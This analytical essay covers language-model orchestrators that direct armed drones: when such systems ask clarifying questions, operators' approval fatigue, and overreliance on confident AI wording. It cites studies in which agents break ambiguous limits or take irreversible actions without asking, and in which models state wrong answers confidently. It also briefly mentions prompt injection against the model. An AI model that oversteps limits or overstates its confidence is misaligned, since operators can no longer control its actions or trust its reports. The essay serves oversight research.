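With 400 examples and an 85 per cent target, engineers would rank the confidences of the correct actions from highest to lowest and use the 341st as the threshold. (The team made its thresholds slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky calibration set.) Suppose the threshold is 0.08. For the river order, the model gives 0.55 to destroying the vehicles, 0.30 to wrecking the crossings, 0.10 to warning shots, 0.03 to watching and reporting, and 0.02 to "not listed". The first three are above the threshold, so the system asks which one the operator wants.

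This method still works when the model is overconfident. If the model often gave correct actions very little confidence during calibration, the threshold falls, more candidate actions pass it, and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which had an odd bias towards the options labelled D and E. It still met the target but needed help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for the main model.

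Asking for help 67 per cent of the time is still a lot. In the kitchen trials, the robot that asked for help chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time and completed the task 76 per cent of the time, compared with 62 and 51 per cent for a robot that never asked. When a robot had to sort food over several steps, it needed help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by training the model so that fewer candidates remain.

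The software is guaranteed to keep the correct action among its candidates in at least 85 per cent of new situations. This guarantees success only if the person always chooses correctly, the robot carries out the action properly, and the text given to the model describes the scene accurately. For example, if the software's map lacks the second bridge, no candidate will include it.

An 85 per cent target would be far too low for a weapon, and a stricter target needs more examples. With 400 examples, the highest achievable target is about 99.75 per cent. Above that, the threshold drops so low that it rules out no candidates, and the system asks every time. A target of 99.9 per cent needs at least 999 examples, each of which a person has to label.

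The guarantee is also an average over situations like those in the calibration set, so it no longer holds when the battlefield changes. Suppose one calibration order in ten involves civilians nearby. The method keeps the correct reading in 60 per cent of those orders and 88 per cent of the others, for an average of 85.2 per cent, which meets its target. If the front then moves into a string of towns and half of all orders involve civilians nearby, the average falls to 74 per cent, although neither the software nor anything on the operator's screen has changed.

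*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in language models generally. When new prompts differ from the calibration set, the method often keeps too few candidates and drops the correct one more often than its stated error rate allows. A robot would then ask too few questions in unfamiliar places, where it should ask more. The paper's partial remedy is to train a program to recognise which calibration examples most resemble the new prompts, then give those examples more weight. This made the results more reliable on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

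Reweighting could help with the move into towns if someone had collected a batch of orders from the towns to compare. But it works only if the same prompt still has the same correct answer. If the enemy starts evacuating the wounded in ordinary troop carriers, the right response to "armoured vehicle approaching the ford" changes while the words stay the same, and reweighting old examples will not reveal the change.

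### How often models ask

A system can also let the language model decide whether to ask, which is the simplest design and the one researchers have tested most. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations led by teachers, emotional supporters and people asking for donations, and had GPT-3.5 write a replacement for each of the leader's turns. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements, which people use to establish that they understand each other. The model's turns were 77.5 per cent less likely to contain one. In emotional support, people asked a clarifying question in about 3 per cent of turns and the model in none. The team also found that training models on people's preferences between answers made these questions and acknowledgements less frequent.

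A later paper, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), used logs of real conversations between users and chatbots. It reports that the chatbots were three times less likely than the users to clarify and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up. The gap in clarifying is less damning than it seems, because users often had to clear up a confusing reply. In a separate set of conversations, human assistants asked for or offered clarification in about 2 per cent of turns, the same rate as the chatbots.

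The team's benchmark of 1,740 opening requests gives stronger evidence. Some requests were clear and others very vague, such as "I need to remove a heart". Models behaved correctly on 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question on about 2 per cent of the others. Early misunderstandings also led to more. The chance that a user had to correct or restate something rose from 12 per cent at the start of a conversation to 30 per cent just after an earlier correction.

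Those models are now old, and they only wrote text. Agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, are closer to an orchestrator. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, first with full instructions and then with the goal, context or limits made ambiguous or left out. It combined five models with four harnesses, the software that feeds a model information and runs its commands, in 20,160 runs. When the instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6 per cent with the fourth.

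The results depended heavily on what was unclear:

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent without a goal usually fails to finish, which the user will notice, but an agent with unclear limits usually finishes the job and may break the limits along the way. Blaming agents for breaking limits that nobody mentioned is a little unfair, though a careful person might have asked whether anything was off limits. The version with ambiguous limits is a fairer test and is closer to "stay away from the village". Agents broke the limits in more than half of those runs.

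Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the success rate would have risen if every agent that asked a question had received complete instructions. The estimated gain was 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but only about 3 when the limits were unclear, because agents seldom asked in those cases. An orchestrator that behaved the same way would be more likely to ask what the drones should do than how far they should stay from the houses.

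Agents also tend to ignore the size of the possible damage, which is L in the decision rule. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave five combinations of model and harness 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, each worded in 32 ways. Agents that acted hit a wrong target in 9.6 per cent of runs when the instruction named a unique target, and in 75.1 per cent when the description was vaguest. The agents asked more questions as the target became less clear. But they acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0 per cent when it would spread through a shared system and be irreversible. Under the ask-or-act rule, they should have acted much less often in the second case.

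Agents asked a question in between 1.7 and 44.5 per cent of runs, depending on both the model and the harness. One OpenAI coding model asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5 per cent in a rival harness, perhaps because OpenAI's harness gives it a tool for asking questions. An armed force therefore can't tell how often an orchestrator will ask just by knowing which model it uses.

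Asking does help when agents are able to do it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from long tasks and let agents question a simulated user. On one group of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original version at least once in three tries. With two pieces of information removed, it solved 39 per cent, and when it could also ask questions, it solved 81 per cent. But GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Google's Gemini models asked too few. Vague wording could also be more harmful than missing information. Given a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas they sometimes noticed when the information was missing altogether. In the river order, "stay away from" is a vague phrase of this kind.

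Counting questions is therefore a poor way to judge a system. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) mentions a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises both needless questions and failures to ask for help. Tests of orchestrators should do the same and report questions about limits separately from questions about goals. None of the agent tests involved weapons or a user under fire, so the exact rates may not apply in those conditions.

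### What a question costs

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, it delays the work, and too many questions make users lose confidence in the system. The harm from delay depends mostly on when the system asks. Twenty seconds hardly matter at dusk, but at three in the morning an approaching vehicle could cover 200 metres in that time. If the penalty for asking rises from 2 points to 40, the break-even chance of a mistake rises from 2 per cent to 40 per cent, so the same software, with the same doubt and the same rule, would ask at nine in the evening but guess at three in the morning.

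Designers can reduce this problem by making the software check for uncertainties during planning, when there is time to ask the operator. For uncertainties that arise later, the options should include holding fire as well as asking and attacking, because a guess is no more accurate when there is less time to ask.

Asking a question is even harder when drones must keep radio silence, because an enemy can use the drone's question or the operator's reply to find the sender. Before launch, the operator's console can display questions without transmitting anything. After launch, a question may be too dangerous to send or may never arrive, so the operator has to decide beforehand what the drones will do without an answer.

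A few questions can settle an order that has many possible readings. The river order can be read as eighteen different missions, but three questions are enough to identify the intended one: what force to use, how far to stay from the village, and when "tonight" ends. Still, questions take the operator's time. In the earlier fan-out example, a ten-second question in every interaction would cut the number of drones that one person can supervise from 11 to 8. An operator who gets many needless questions may also start answering them without thought, much as people do with approval prompts.

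Short questions demand less of the operator. In its version of the rule, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies no penalty to questions and answers up to a set number of words, then a penalty that rises with length. A soldier under fire would welcome short questions, but the shortest are also the most likely to steer the answer.

Suppose the system asks, "Destroy them at the ford or at the bridge?" An operator who answers "the ford" has chosen a place and has also accepted, without discussing it, that the drones should destroy the vehicles instead of firing warning shots. The question left out the most important choice. Multiple-choice questions make this omission likely, but they are technically convenient. Dong and colleagues allow only closed questions because the calculation would otherwise be too large, and Ren and colleagues present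 the remaining candidates as a menu. The menu's fifth option, "not listed here", helps, but the operator still has to think of the missing answer. For an armed mission, it would be safer to ask "How should the drones stop them?" first and ask about places afterwards. This takes a few seconds longer but leaves the decision to use force with the operator.

### Is ordinary language fit for command?

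In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone (2026) argues that the problem lies in the language and that better models won't remove it. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer must spell out everything the machine needs. Ordinary language developed among people who shared surroundings and a culture, so they could leave much unsaid. Their interests also partly conflicted, so vagueness was sometimes useful.

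Armies have tried to make ordinary language less ambiguous with standard vocabularies, fixed formats for orders and readback, but soldiers still misunderstand one another. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, a disaster that followed a vague order. The military methods also rely on common training and on trust, which depends partly on soldiers, unlike machines, being able to feel shame or face punishment. Models will improve, Freestone writes, but "the medium (NL) will not" (NL stands for natural language). Freestone recommends that the army use language models for summaries, translation and office work, and keep them out of battlefield decisions and autonomous operations.

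Conversation can clarify an ambiguous order. A lieutenant who hears "stay away from the village" can ask how far. Freestone quotes an older study of why beginners struggle to program, which explains that a computer "cannot infer from context or enter into a clarification dialog". Language models can now sometimes do both, so part of the historical case against commanding machines in plain language no longer holds. A precise order is also not necessarily a good one, since a 500-metre limit does not protect villagers who have moved beyond it.

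Freestone accepts some of this. As a "minimum safeguard" for the uses it permits, the paper recommends clarifying questions and back briefing, in which the system restates the user's intent in its own words. It notes that both reduce speed and flexibility, but also that users gradually learn to give fuller instructions when a system asks them questions.

The reply rebuts the claim that plain language can never convey a precise order. It is a much weaker defence of a system that relies on the model to start the repair, because someone first has to notice that a repair is needed. If the operator means midnight and the model interprets the order as sunrise with high confidence, neither has a reason to ask, and the agent tests suggest that models are especially poor at detecting unclear limits. Freestone also raises a danger that questions can't fix. Language models receive instructions and data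 in the same form, so an enemy may be able to plant text in a document or message that the model then treats as an order. The planted order may be clear enough that the model has no ambiguity to ask about.

A sturdier design would use ordinary software outside the language model to check for missing information, rather than relying on the model to detect it. The software would hold a short list of items that every armed mission needs: the kind of force, the targets, the area, the end time and the distance from civilians. It would block planning until the operator had supplied each one, and for the distance it would accept a number of metres but not the word "away". The language model would still turn speech into entries and ask for whatever was missing. For the river order, the system would ask about the distance every time, without estimating any probability.

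This brings back much of the menu that plain language was supposed to replace, and Freestone is right that such structure reduces flexibility. It also covers only the doubts that designers foresaw. A form may have a box for the distance from the village but none for people sheltering in a barn outside it. In that case, the operator still depends on the model to detect that a question is needed.

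## Confirmation prompts and routine approval

Once the operator has supplied the missing details, the system can finish its plan and ask for approval. At three in the morning it might ask again, "Two armoured vehicles at the ford. Attack?", and the operator might answer "yes". The log entry would look the same whether the operator had made a judgement about these two vehicles or answered by reflex after hours of saying yes to other requests.

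"Approval" is used loosely for several acts. Assent means agreeing to something the system has prepared. A readback only repeats the order. Independent verification means checking the target against evidence other than the system's own conclusion, for example by studying the camera image before reading the label "armoured vehicle". The table shows what each act can add to the five conditions for control.

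| Condition | Assent | Readback | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Adds none | Of the order only | Of the target and its surroundings |
| Intent | Only if the prompt shows how the system read the order | Yes, as far as the words go | Shows whether the target is within the limits |
| Decision | Only if the person knows enough to refuse | No | Supplies the grounds for one |
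| Intervention | A chance to refuse beforehand | A chance to correct the order | None |
| Responsibility | Records who agreed | Records what the order was | Records what evidence the person had |

A confirmation prompt ensures that somebody answers, but a "yes" is a decision on the attack only if the operator has checked the target, knows enough to refuse and has time to do so.

Readback catches lost words well, which is why pilots repeat a controller's instruction while the controller listens for mistakes. But "stay away from the village" sounds correct whether the software has stored 500 metres or 50, so the system should read back the distance too. Even with the distance included, a readback doesn't account for anything that arrives after it is given.

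The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, has published a proposal for something similar at the moment of attack. An operator would state the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the AI model and where the data came from, and the commander would acknowledge each item by name before authorising. This would reveal when a recommendation rests on data of unknown origin. But none of the four items describes the target, so a commander can acknowledge a confidence score of 0.94 without knowing who is in the vehicle. The proposal includes no trial data.

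### How attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a repeated signal. Most of the evidence comes from computer security warnings, and it suggests that habituation starts almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found that visual processing dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repeat.

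A three-week field experiment tested whether people respond less correctly to a warning as it becomes familiar, which reduced brain activity alone does not show. Each weekday, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from a store that the researchers presented as independent. The researchers told them to refuse any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. At first the students refused 87 per cent of these apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused only 55 per cent.

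The students had seen fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings were dangerous, so they had plenty of practice at refusing. An operator whose system is nearly always right would get much less practice. The students also suffered no harm when they accepted a bad app, and some may have learned that accepting one has no consequences. Operators could learn the same from a long run of approvals that turned out well, or that seemed to because nobody inspected the wreckage.

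Trivial messages can make people pay less attention to important ones. In *The Fog of Warnings*, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 600 people did an online task, most of them sorting pictures into photographs and cartoons. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, and others saw it after dismissing 14 routine notices about their score. When the warning looked much like the notices, about 25 per cent of the first group clicked through it, compared with about 46 per cent of the second. When it looked quite unlike them, there was no clear difference between the groups, although few people in either clicked through it.

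Suppose the river system asks for approval every time one drone lands to change its battery and another replaces it. With six drones in the air, each replaced every 40 minutes, the operator will have approved 54 swaps by three in the morning. The fifty-fifth prompt might then be "Attack?", spoken in the same synthetic voice and requiring the same one-word answer as the battery swaps.

Training and fear of a mistake should make a soldier deciding whether to kill someone less prone to habituation than a student choosing apps, though how much less is unclear. The speed of the change in the brain suggests that habituation is largely involuntary, so operators can't be relied on to prevent it by trying harder.

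### What high approval rates mean

Hospitals have had this problem for decades with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drug interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. Many of these overrides were sensible, since a doctor may know that a patient has taken the flagged drugs together safely for years. In a 2014 study of American outpatient care, Karen Nanji and colleagues judged about half of overrides appropriate. Overriding an alert also differs from approving a strike, because the doctor is rejecting the software's advice and the operator is accepting it, but both are clearing an interruption to get on with the job.

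Coding agents are a closer match, because in their cautious settings they ask permission before running a command. These requests can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts.

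A 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself show that users approve commands carelessly, because they may have refused exactly the 3 per cent that were dangerous. Testing this requires planting a command that users should refuse. Anthropic had a research firm do this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

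These numbers may overstate the problem a little. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Those who had passed 50 prompts may already have been the fastest to click, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts in its product with an automatic check. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

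Many users also switch the prompts off. Nearly half of the tool's command-line users have set standing permissions for shell commands, almost all of them broad enough to allow practically any command. An operator at the river who grows tired of being asked could do the same just by saying, "Stop checking with me about vehicles at the ford."

More encouragingly, when the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. People can form an opinion about a plan, and they may need only a sentence to send it back. So the river operator might study the plan quite carefully at dusk, but the vehicles appear later, when the system is sending single prompts.

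### Evidence from the military

Mary Cummings argued in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution. An example comes from the 2003 war in Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse. A crew member who went along with the machine was doing what the organisation expected, so it would be unfair to blame the whole failure on individual inattention.

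Operators can also err by rejecting correct advice. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Teaching operators to distrust their screens would not have saved the passengers, so operators need to be able to tell good advice from bad.

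Horowitz and Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the advice as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of these rounds. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was highest, at 25 per cent, among people with a moderate background in AI, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short course on AI could therefore increase an operator's reliance on its advice before further training reduces it.

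Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in training, while the public switched at about the same rate for both.

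This is good news for armies, but the cadets knew more about AI and were better at identifying the aircraft to begin with, so their military training may not be the cause. Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds counted. That figure is probably too high, because the number of rounds matches all the easier ones with AI advice and so seems to include cases where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to reject. The same problem would make the rates for following wrong advice too low. The whole survey, with ten aircraft to judge, took the cadets about 12 minutes, so it measured how they respond to a machine's advice while fresh, when habituation had hardly begun.

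The best-known case of alleged routine approval is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. He also reported that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time and had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people.

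The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not an autonomous system, and that its tools were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", as quoted in The Cove. It called the magazine's figures baseless and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting and attribute the problem to how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

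These accounts disagree about what happened, but in both, an independent examination is supposed to be the safeguard. If officers checked only whether the target was a man, their check had almost no bearing on whether he was a militant. A list of approvals can't settle the dispute, but records of what each officer opened, and for how long, might.

The 2026 war with Iran has not yet produced a clearer case of routine approval. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that human approval in American and Israeli targeting has become nominal because incentives and pressure for speed undermine it. They also write that Claude, working inside the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, almost certainly picked out the Iranian school that American forces struck on the first day. Their support for this is thin. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline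 suggests that the blame placed on AI belongs elsewhere. The strike is therefore not yet evidence that a language model chose the target, or that the person who approved it did so by habit.

### Fourteen errors with a signature

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones stops 6 and approves 14. If the reviewer also approves every correct recommendation, errors fall from 2 per cent of recommendations to 1.4 per cent of approvals. This is a useful but modest gain for a step that people often treat as the main safeguard. At the coding testers' rate of 13.6 per cent, the reviewer would approve about 17 of the 20.

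Real reviewers also block some good recommendations. If this one wrongly blocks 5 per cent of them, it stops 49 lawful attacks and prevents 6 wrongful ones, so about eight of every nine refusals are mistakes. A commander who sees only that record may well tell the reviewer to refuse less.

As the number of requests rises, a reviewer has more errors to catch and less time to check each request. The table is for one reviewer working an eight-hour shift with a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The catch rates are assumptions, chosen to show what happens if checking gets worse as the time per request falls.

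| Recommendations per shift | Time for each | Wrong | Share caught | Wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 115 seconds | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 500 | 58 seconds | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| 2,000 | 14 seconds | 40 | 15% | 34 |

Eight times as many recommendations lead to 34 times as many wrongful approvals, even though the software is equally accurate. The description "98 per cent accurate, with a human approving every strike" would be true of every row of the table.

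Increases on this scale are realistic. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the invasion of Iraq with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. If the output is similar, each person answers for about a hundred times as much. A more accurate system offsets some of this. If the error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the 2,000 recommendations in the last row contain 4 errors. But the reviewer then sees one error in 500 cases, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

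Longer checks would also require few extra staff. If the disputed Lavender figures are taken at face value, spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people would take about 206 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take about 3,080 hours, or 13 people working eight-hour shifts for a month. An army that size could easily spare them, so the shortage of time would be largely a choice, which it is not for missile-defence crews.

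### Remedies and their costs

The easiest improvement is to ask for approval less often. Nobody needs to approve a battery swap, and dropping those prompts would remove 54 of the first 55 at the river. The remaining prompt should look and sound unlike anything else the system produces, since Vance and colleagues found that habituation carried over mainly between messages that resembled each other. Someone then has to decide which actions are routine, and what counts as routine tends to change. A sensible fixed rule is that any use of force gets its own prompt, regardless of the software's confidence level. These prompts can also vary in strictness, for instance by requiring a longer check when the data is old or people are nearby.

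Designers can slow habituation by varying a warning's appearance. In the phone experiment, students whose warnings varied in colour, layout or animation refused 76 per cent of dangerous apps after three weeks, compared with 55 per cent for students who saw a fixed design. Their refusal rate had also fallen, from 87 per cent. Varying the appearance has a drawback on a weapon, because an operator in a hurry needs to find "refuse" in the same place every time. It would be safer to vary the content, such as which fact about the target the operator has to confirm.

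Making people interact with the information in a prompt works better than highlighting it. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) had people dismiss the same dialog box repeatedly for several minutes, then replaced a previously unimportant line of text with an instruction to choose the other button. Only 14 per cent obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared. Highlighting the line in yellow made no real difference (15 per cent). Designs that delayed the button or made people run the mouse across the text raised the figure to between 43 and 59 per cent, and making people retype the text raised it to 73 per cent. A follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, *Harder to Ignore?*, compared people with little and much exposure. Without any of these designs, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to a third. Repetition made no difference with the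 two designs that made people interact with the changed text.

Making people pay attention to a prompt does not ensure that they judge it well. In another of the 2013 experiments, people had to decide whether to install software from "Miicr0s0ft", a misspelling meant to arouse suspicion. Of the 96 who had to retype the name first, 31 installed the software anyway, and 23 of those 31 could pick out the false name afterwards, so they had read it before going ahead. Retyping was also the slowest design, which matters when a vehicle is moving.

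An operator who has to repeat "two armoured vehicles, ford" before a strike would likewise be copying the machine's label. It would be better to have the operator describe the target first. The system shows the camera picture without a label and prompts the operator with "What do you see?" The operator says, "Two carriers, one with a cross on the roof." If the software has classified both as troop carriers, the descriptions conflict and the drones hold fire. Speech suits this check because a spoken description takes only a few seconds and lets the operator keep looking at the picture.

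No experiment here compares this design with an ordinary prompt, but there is a hint in its favour. The cadets, who committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, followed wrong advice fairly rarely, while the coding testers, who only had to approve commands, let 86 per cent of the dangerous ones through. The tasks were very different, so committing first may explain only part of the gap. The method fails when the picture is too poor to describe. The operator can then truthfully say only "I can't tell", and the system has to accept that as a refusal.

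Planted test cases would show how well these measures work. The system would occasionally present a false target, such as a recorded picture of an ambulance labelled as a troop carrier, and log whether the operator refuses to approve it. Tests may also improve vigilance, because people are more likely to overlook things they rarely encounter. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half the images and 30 per cent of targets that appeared in one image in a hundred. Adding 20 planted errors to the 20 real ones in every 1,000 recommendations would roughly double how often the operator sees an error.

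If operators catch about 30 per cent of planted mistakes, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 tests. At one test for every 50 real prompts, that would take 4,000 prompts, so a commander could learn a unit's rate fairly soon but would wait a long time for a single operator's. Tests also take up operators' attention, and they cover only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. They carry a danger specific to weapons, because an operator who suspects that an ambulance on the screen is a test may not take the next real one seriously. Engineers must also ensure that approving a test can never release a weapon.

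The Cove recommends a second authority for strikes above some threshold of risk to civilians. If each reviewer independently catches 30 per cent of errors, adding a second reduces wrongful approvals from 14 to about 10. But reviewers are seldom independent. The second may defer to the first, and errors that fool one person tend to fool another. Anthropic's test gives a rough measure of this overlap. Its automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands and missed 116. The human testers caught 6 of those 116, or 5 per cent, compared with their overall rate of 13.6 per cent.

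The Cove also offers a script for the legal officer who advises the commander. The first question is, rightly, whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". But in the scene that introduces the proposal, the legal officer has 30 seconds for the script's five questions, or six seconds each. Under that pressure, the script could itself become a formality.

The automatic check did much better than the people, and Anthropic concluded roughly that it could replace human approval in routine coding, while still recommending that people review high-stakes changes themselves. An army would still need the person, who is there to decide as well as to catch errors, because a more accurate filter doesn't make that decision for them. Software can serve as an extra reviewer if it can stop a strike but not approve one. It might not catch 89 per cent of wrong targets,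 though, because an ambulance seen from above at night is harder to recognise than a command to delete a database.

An extra reviewer of either kind adds little without separate evidence. If a database lists a school as a military building, every reviewer who consults it will approve the strike, however many there are. At the ford, one reviewer could study the unlabelled picture while another checks whether any medical unit has reported moving wounded along that road. That takes another trained person on every shift, and armies want orchestrators in large part because they are short of trained people.

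## Fluent and confident wording as a cause of overreliance

When the picture from the ford is too poor to judge, the operator has to rely mostly on the system's wording. The system could describe the same sensor readings as "armoured column confirmed at the ford" or as "three vehicles, 70% likely armoured, last seen four minutes ago". The operator would probably say "yes" more quickly to the first, although it contains less information, because "confirmed" sounds as if somebody has already checked.

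Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it more broadly, as relying on language models beyond what their capabilities warrant. Under the narrower definition, researchers can measure overreliance as the share of outputs known to be wrong that people accept. An operator who receives 20 wrong reports and acts on 14 has an overreliance rate of 70 per cent.

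*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. An operator may distrust the software yet approve its targets for lack of time, or trust it and still check every picture. Asking operators how much they trust a system therefore doesn't measure overreliance. Conversation logs don't measure it either, since they show what users typed next but seldom what they believed or went on to do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) tries to address this by linking people's behaviour during a conversation to their measured overreliance, as a first step towards detecting it in real time.

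### Counting both kinds of error

Accepting a correct report is justified reliance, while rejecting one is underreliance, the opposite of overreliance. A warning can reduce one of these two errors while increasing the other, so an experiment has to count both.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested the effect of an AI's wording with 404 people. Most of them answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers stated plainly. For two other groups, half the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

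| Answers shown | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All stated plainly | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| Half with "I'm not sure" | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Half with "There is uncertainty" | 59.9% | 11.3% |

Each of the lower two rows mixes doubtful answers with plain ones, which hides the fact that participants accepted fewer right answers when the wording was doubtful. In the impersonal group, they accepted 95 per cent of right answers when the wording was plain and 83 per cent when it was doubtful. Their acceptance of wrong answers fell from 67 to 52 per cent. First-person doubt reduced acceptance of right answers by only about three percentage points, but it also reduced acceptance of wrong answers by less. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

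Whether this trade is worth making depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose an orchestrator puts "There is uncertainty" on all of its 1,000 reports, and operators react as the participants did. If half the reports are wrong, as in the experiment, operators accept 76 fewer wrong reports and reject about 60 more correct ones. If only 20 are wrong, they accept 3 fewer wrong reports and reject about 115 more correct ones. A commander might still prefer the warnings, since three wrongful strikes can matter more than 115 missed or delayed ones, but somebody would probably switch them off after a few nights of so many correct reports being rejected.

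The warning would do much less harm if it appeared mainly on wrong reports. In the experiment it didn't, because the researchers chose at random which answers to word as uncertain.

A fourth group received no AI answers and mostly searched the web instead. On the questions that Copilot had answered wrongly, this group erred only 35 per cent of the time, less often than any group with AI help. Doubtful wording therefore undid only part of the harm from the wrong answers.

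### When "confirmed" is true 80 per cent of the time

Calibration is the match between how confident statements sound and how often they are true. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) gives the usual test, which is that answers a model gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right about 80 per cent of the time. Wording can be tested in the same way. Suppose that 80 of every 100 reports worded as "confirmed" are true, but operators take the word to mean that 95 are. An operator who opens the camera image only when they think the risk of error is above 10 per cent would open it for all of these reports if they knew the risk was 20 per cent, but opens it for none because they believe the risk is 5 per cent.

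An operator deciding which reports to check needs more than good calibration. If 80 per cent of a system's reports are true and the system labels every one "80% likely", it is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't help the operator choose between them. The wording also has to separate true reports from false ones, which researchers call discrimination. They measure it by how often a randomly chosen true report has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

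Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both measures on 301 people. Participants read a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which the participants never saw. The internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for discrimination, while people reading the model's ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. By the discrimination measure, the ordinary explanations lost more than half of the useful information in the internal probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

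Much of the loss comes from how models word their answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. Without special instructions, the models expressed certainty or doubt in only about one answer in twenty. When the researchers asked them to express how certain they were, most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47 per cent of the confident answers were wrong.

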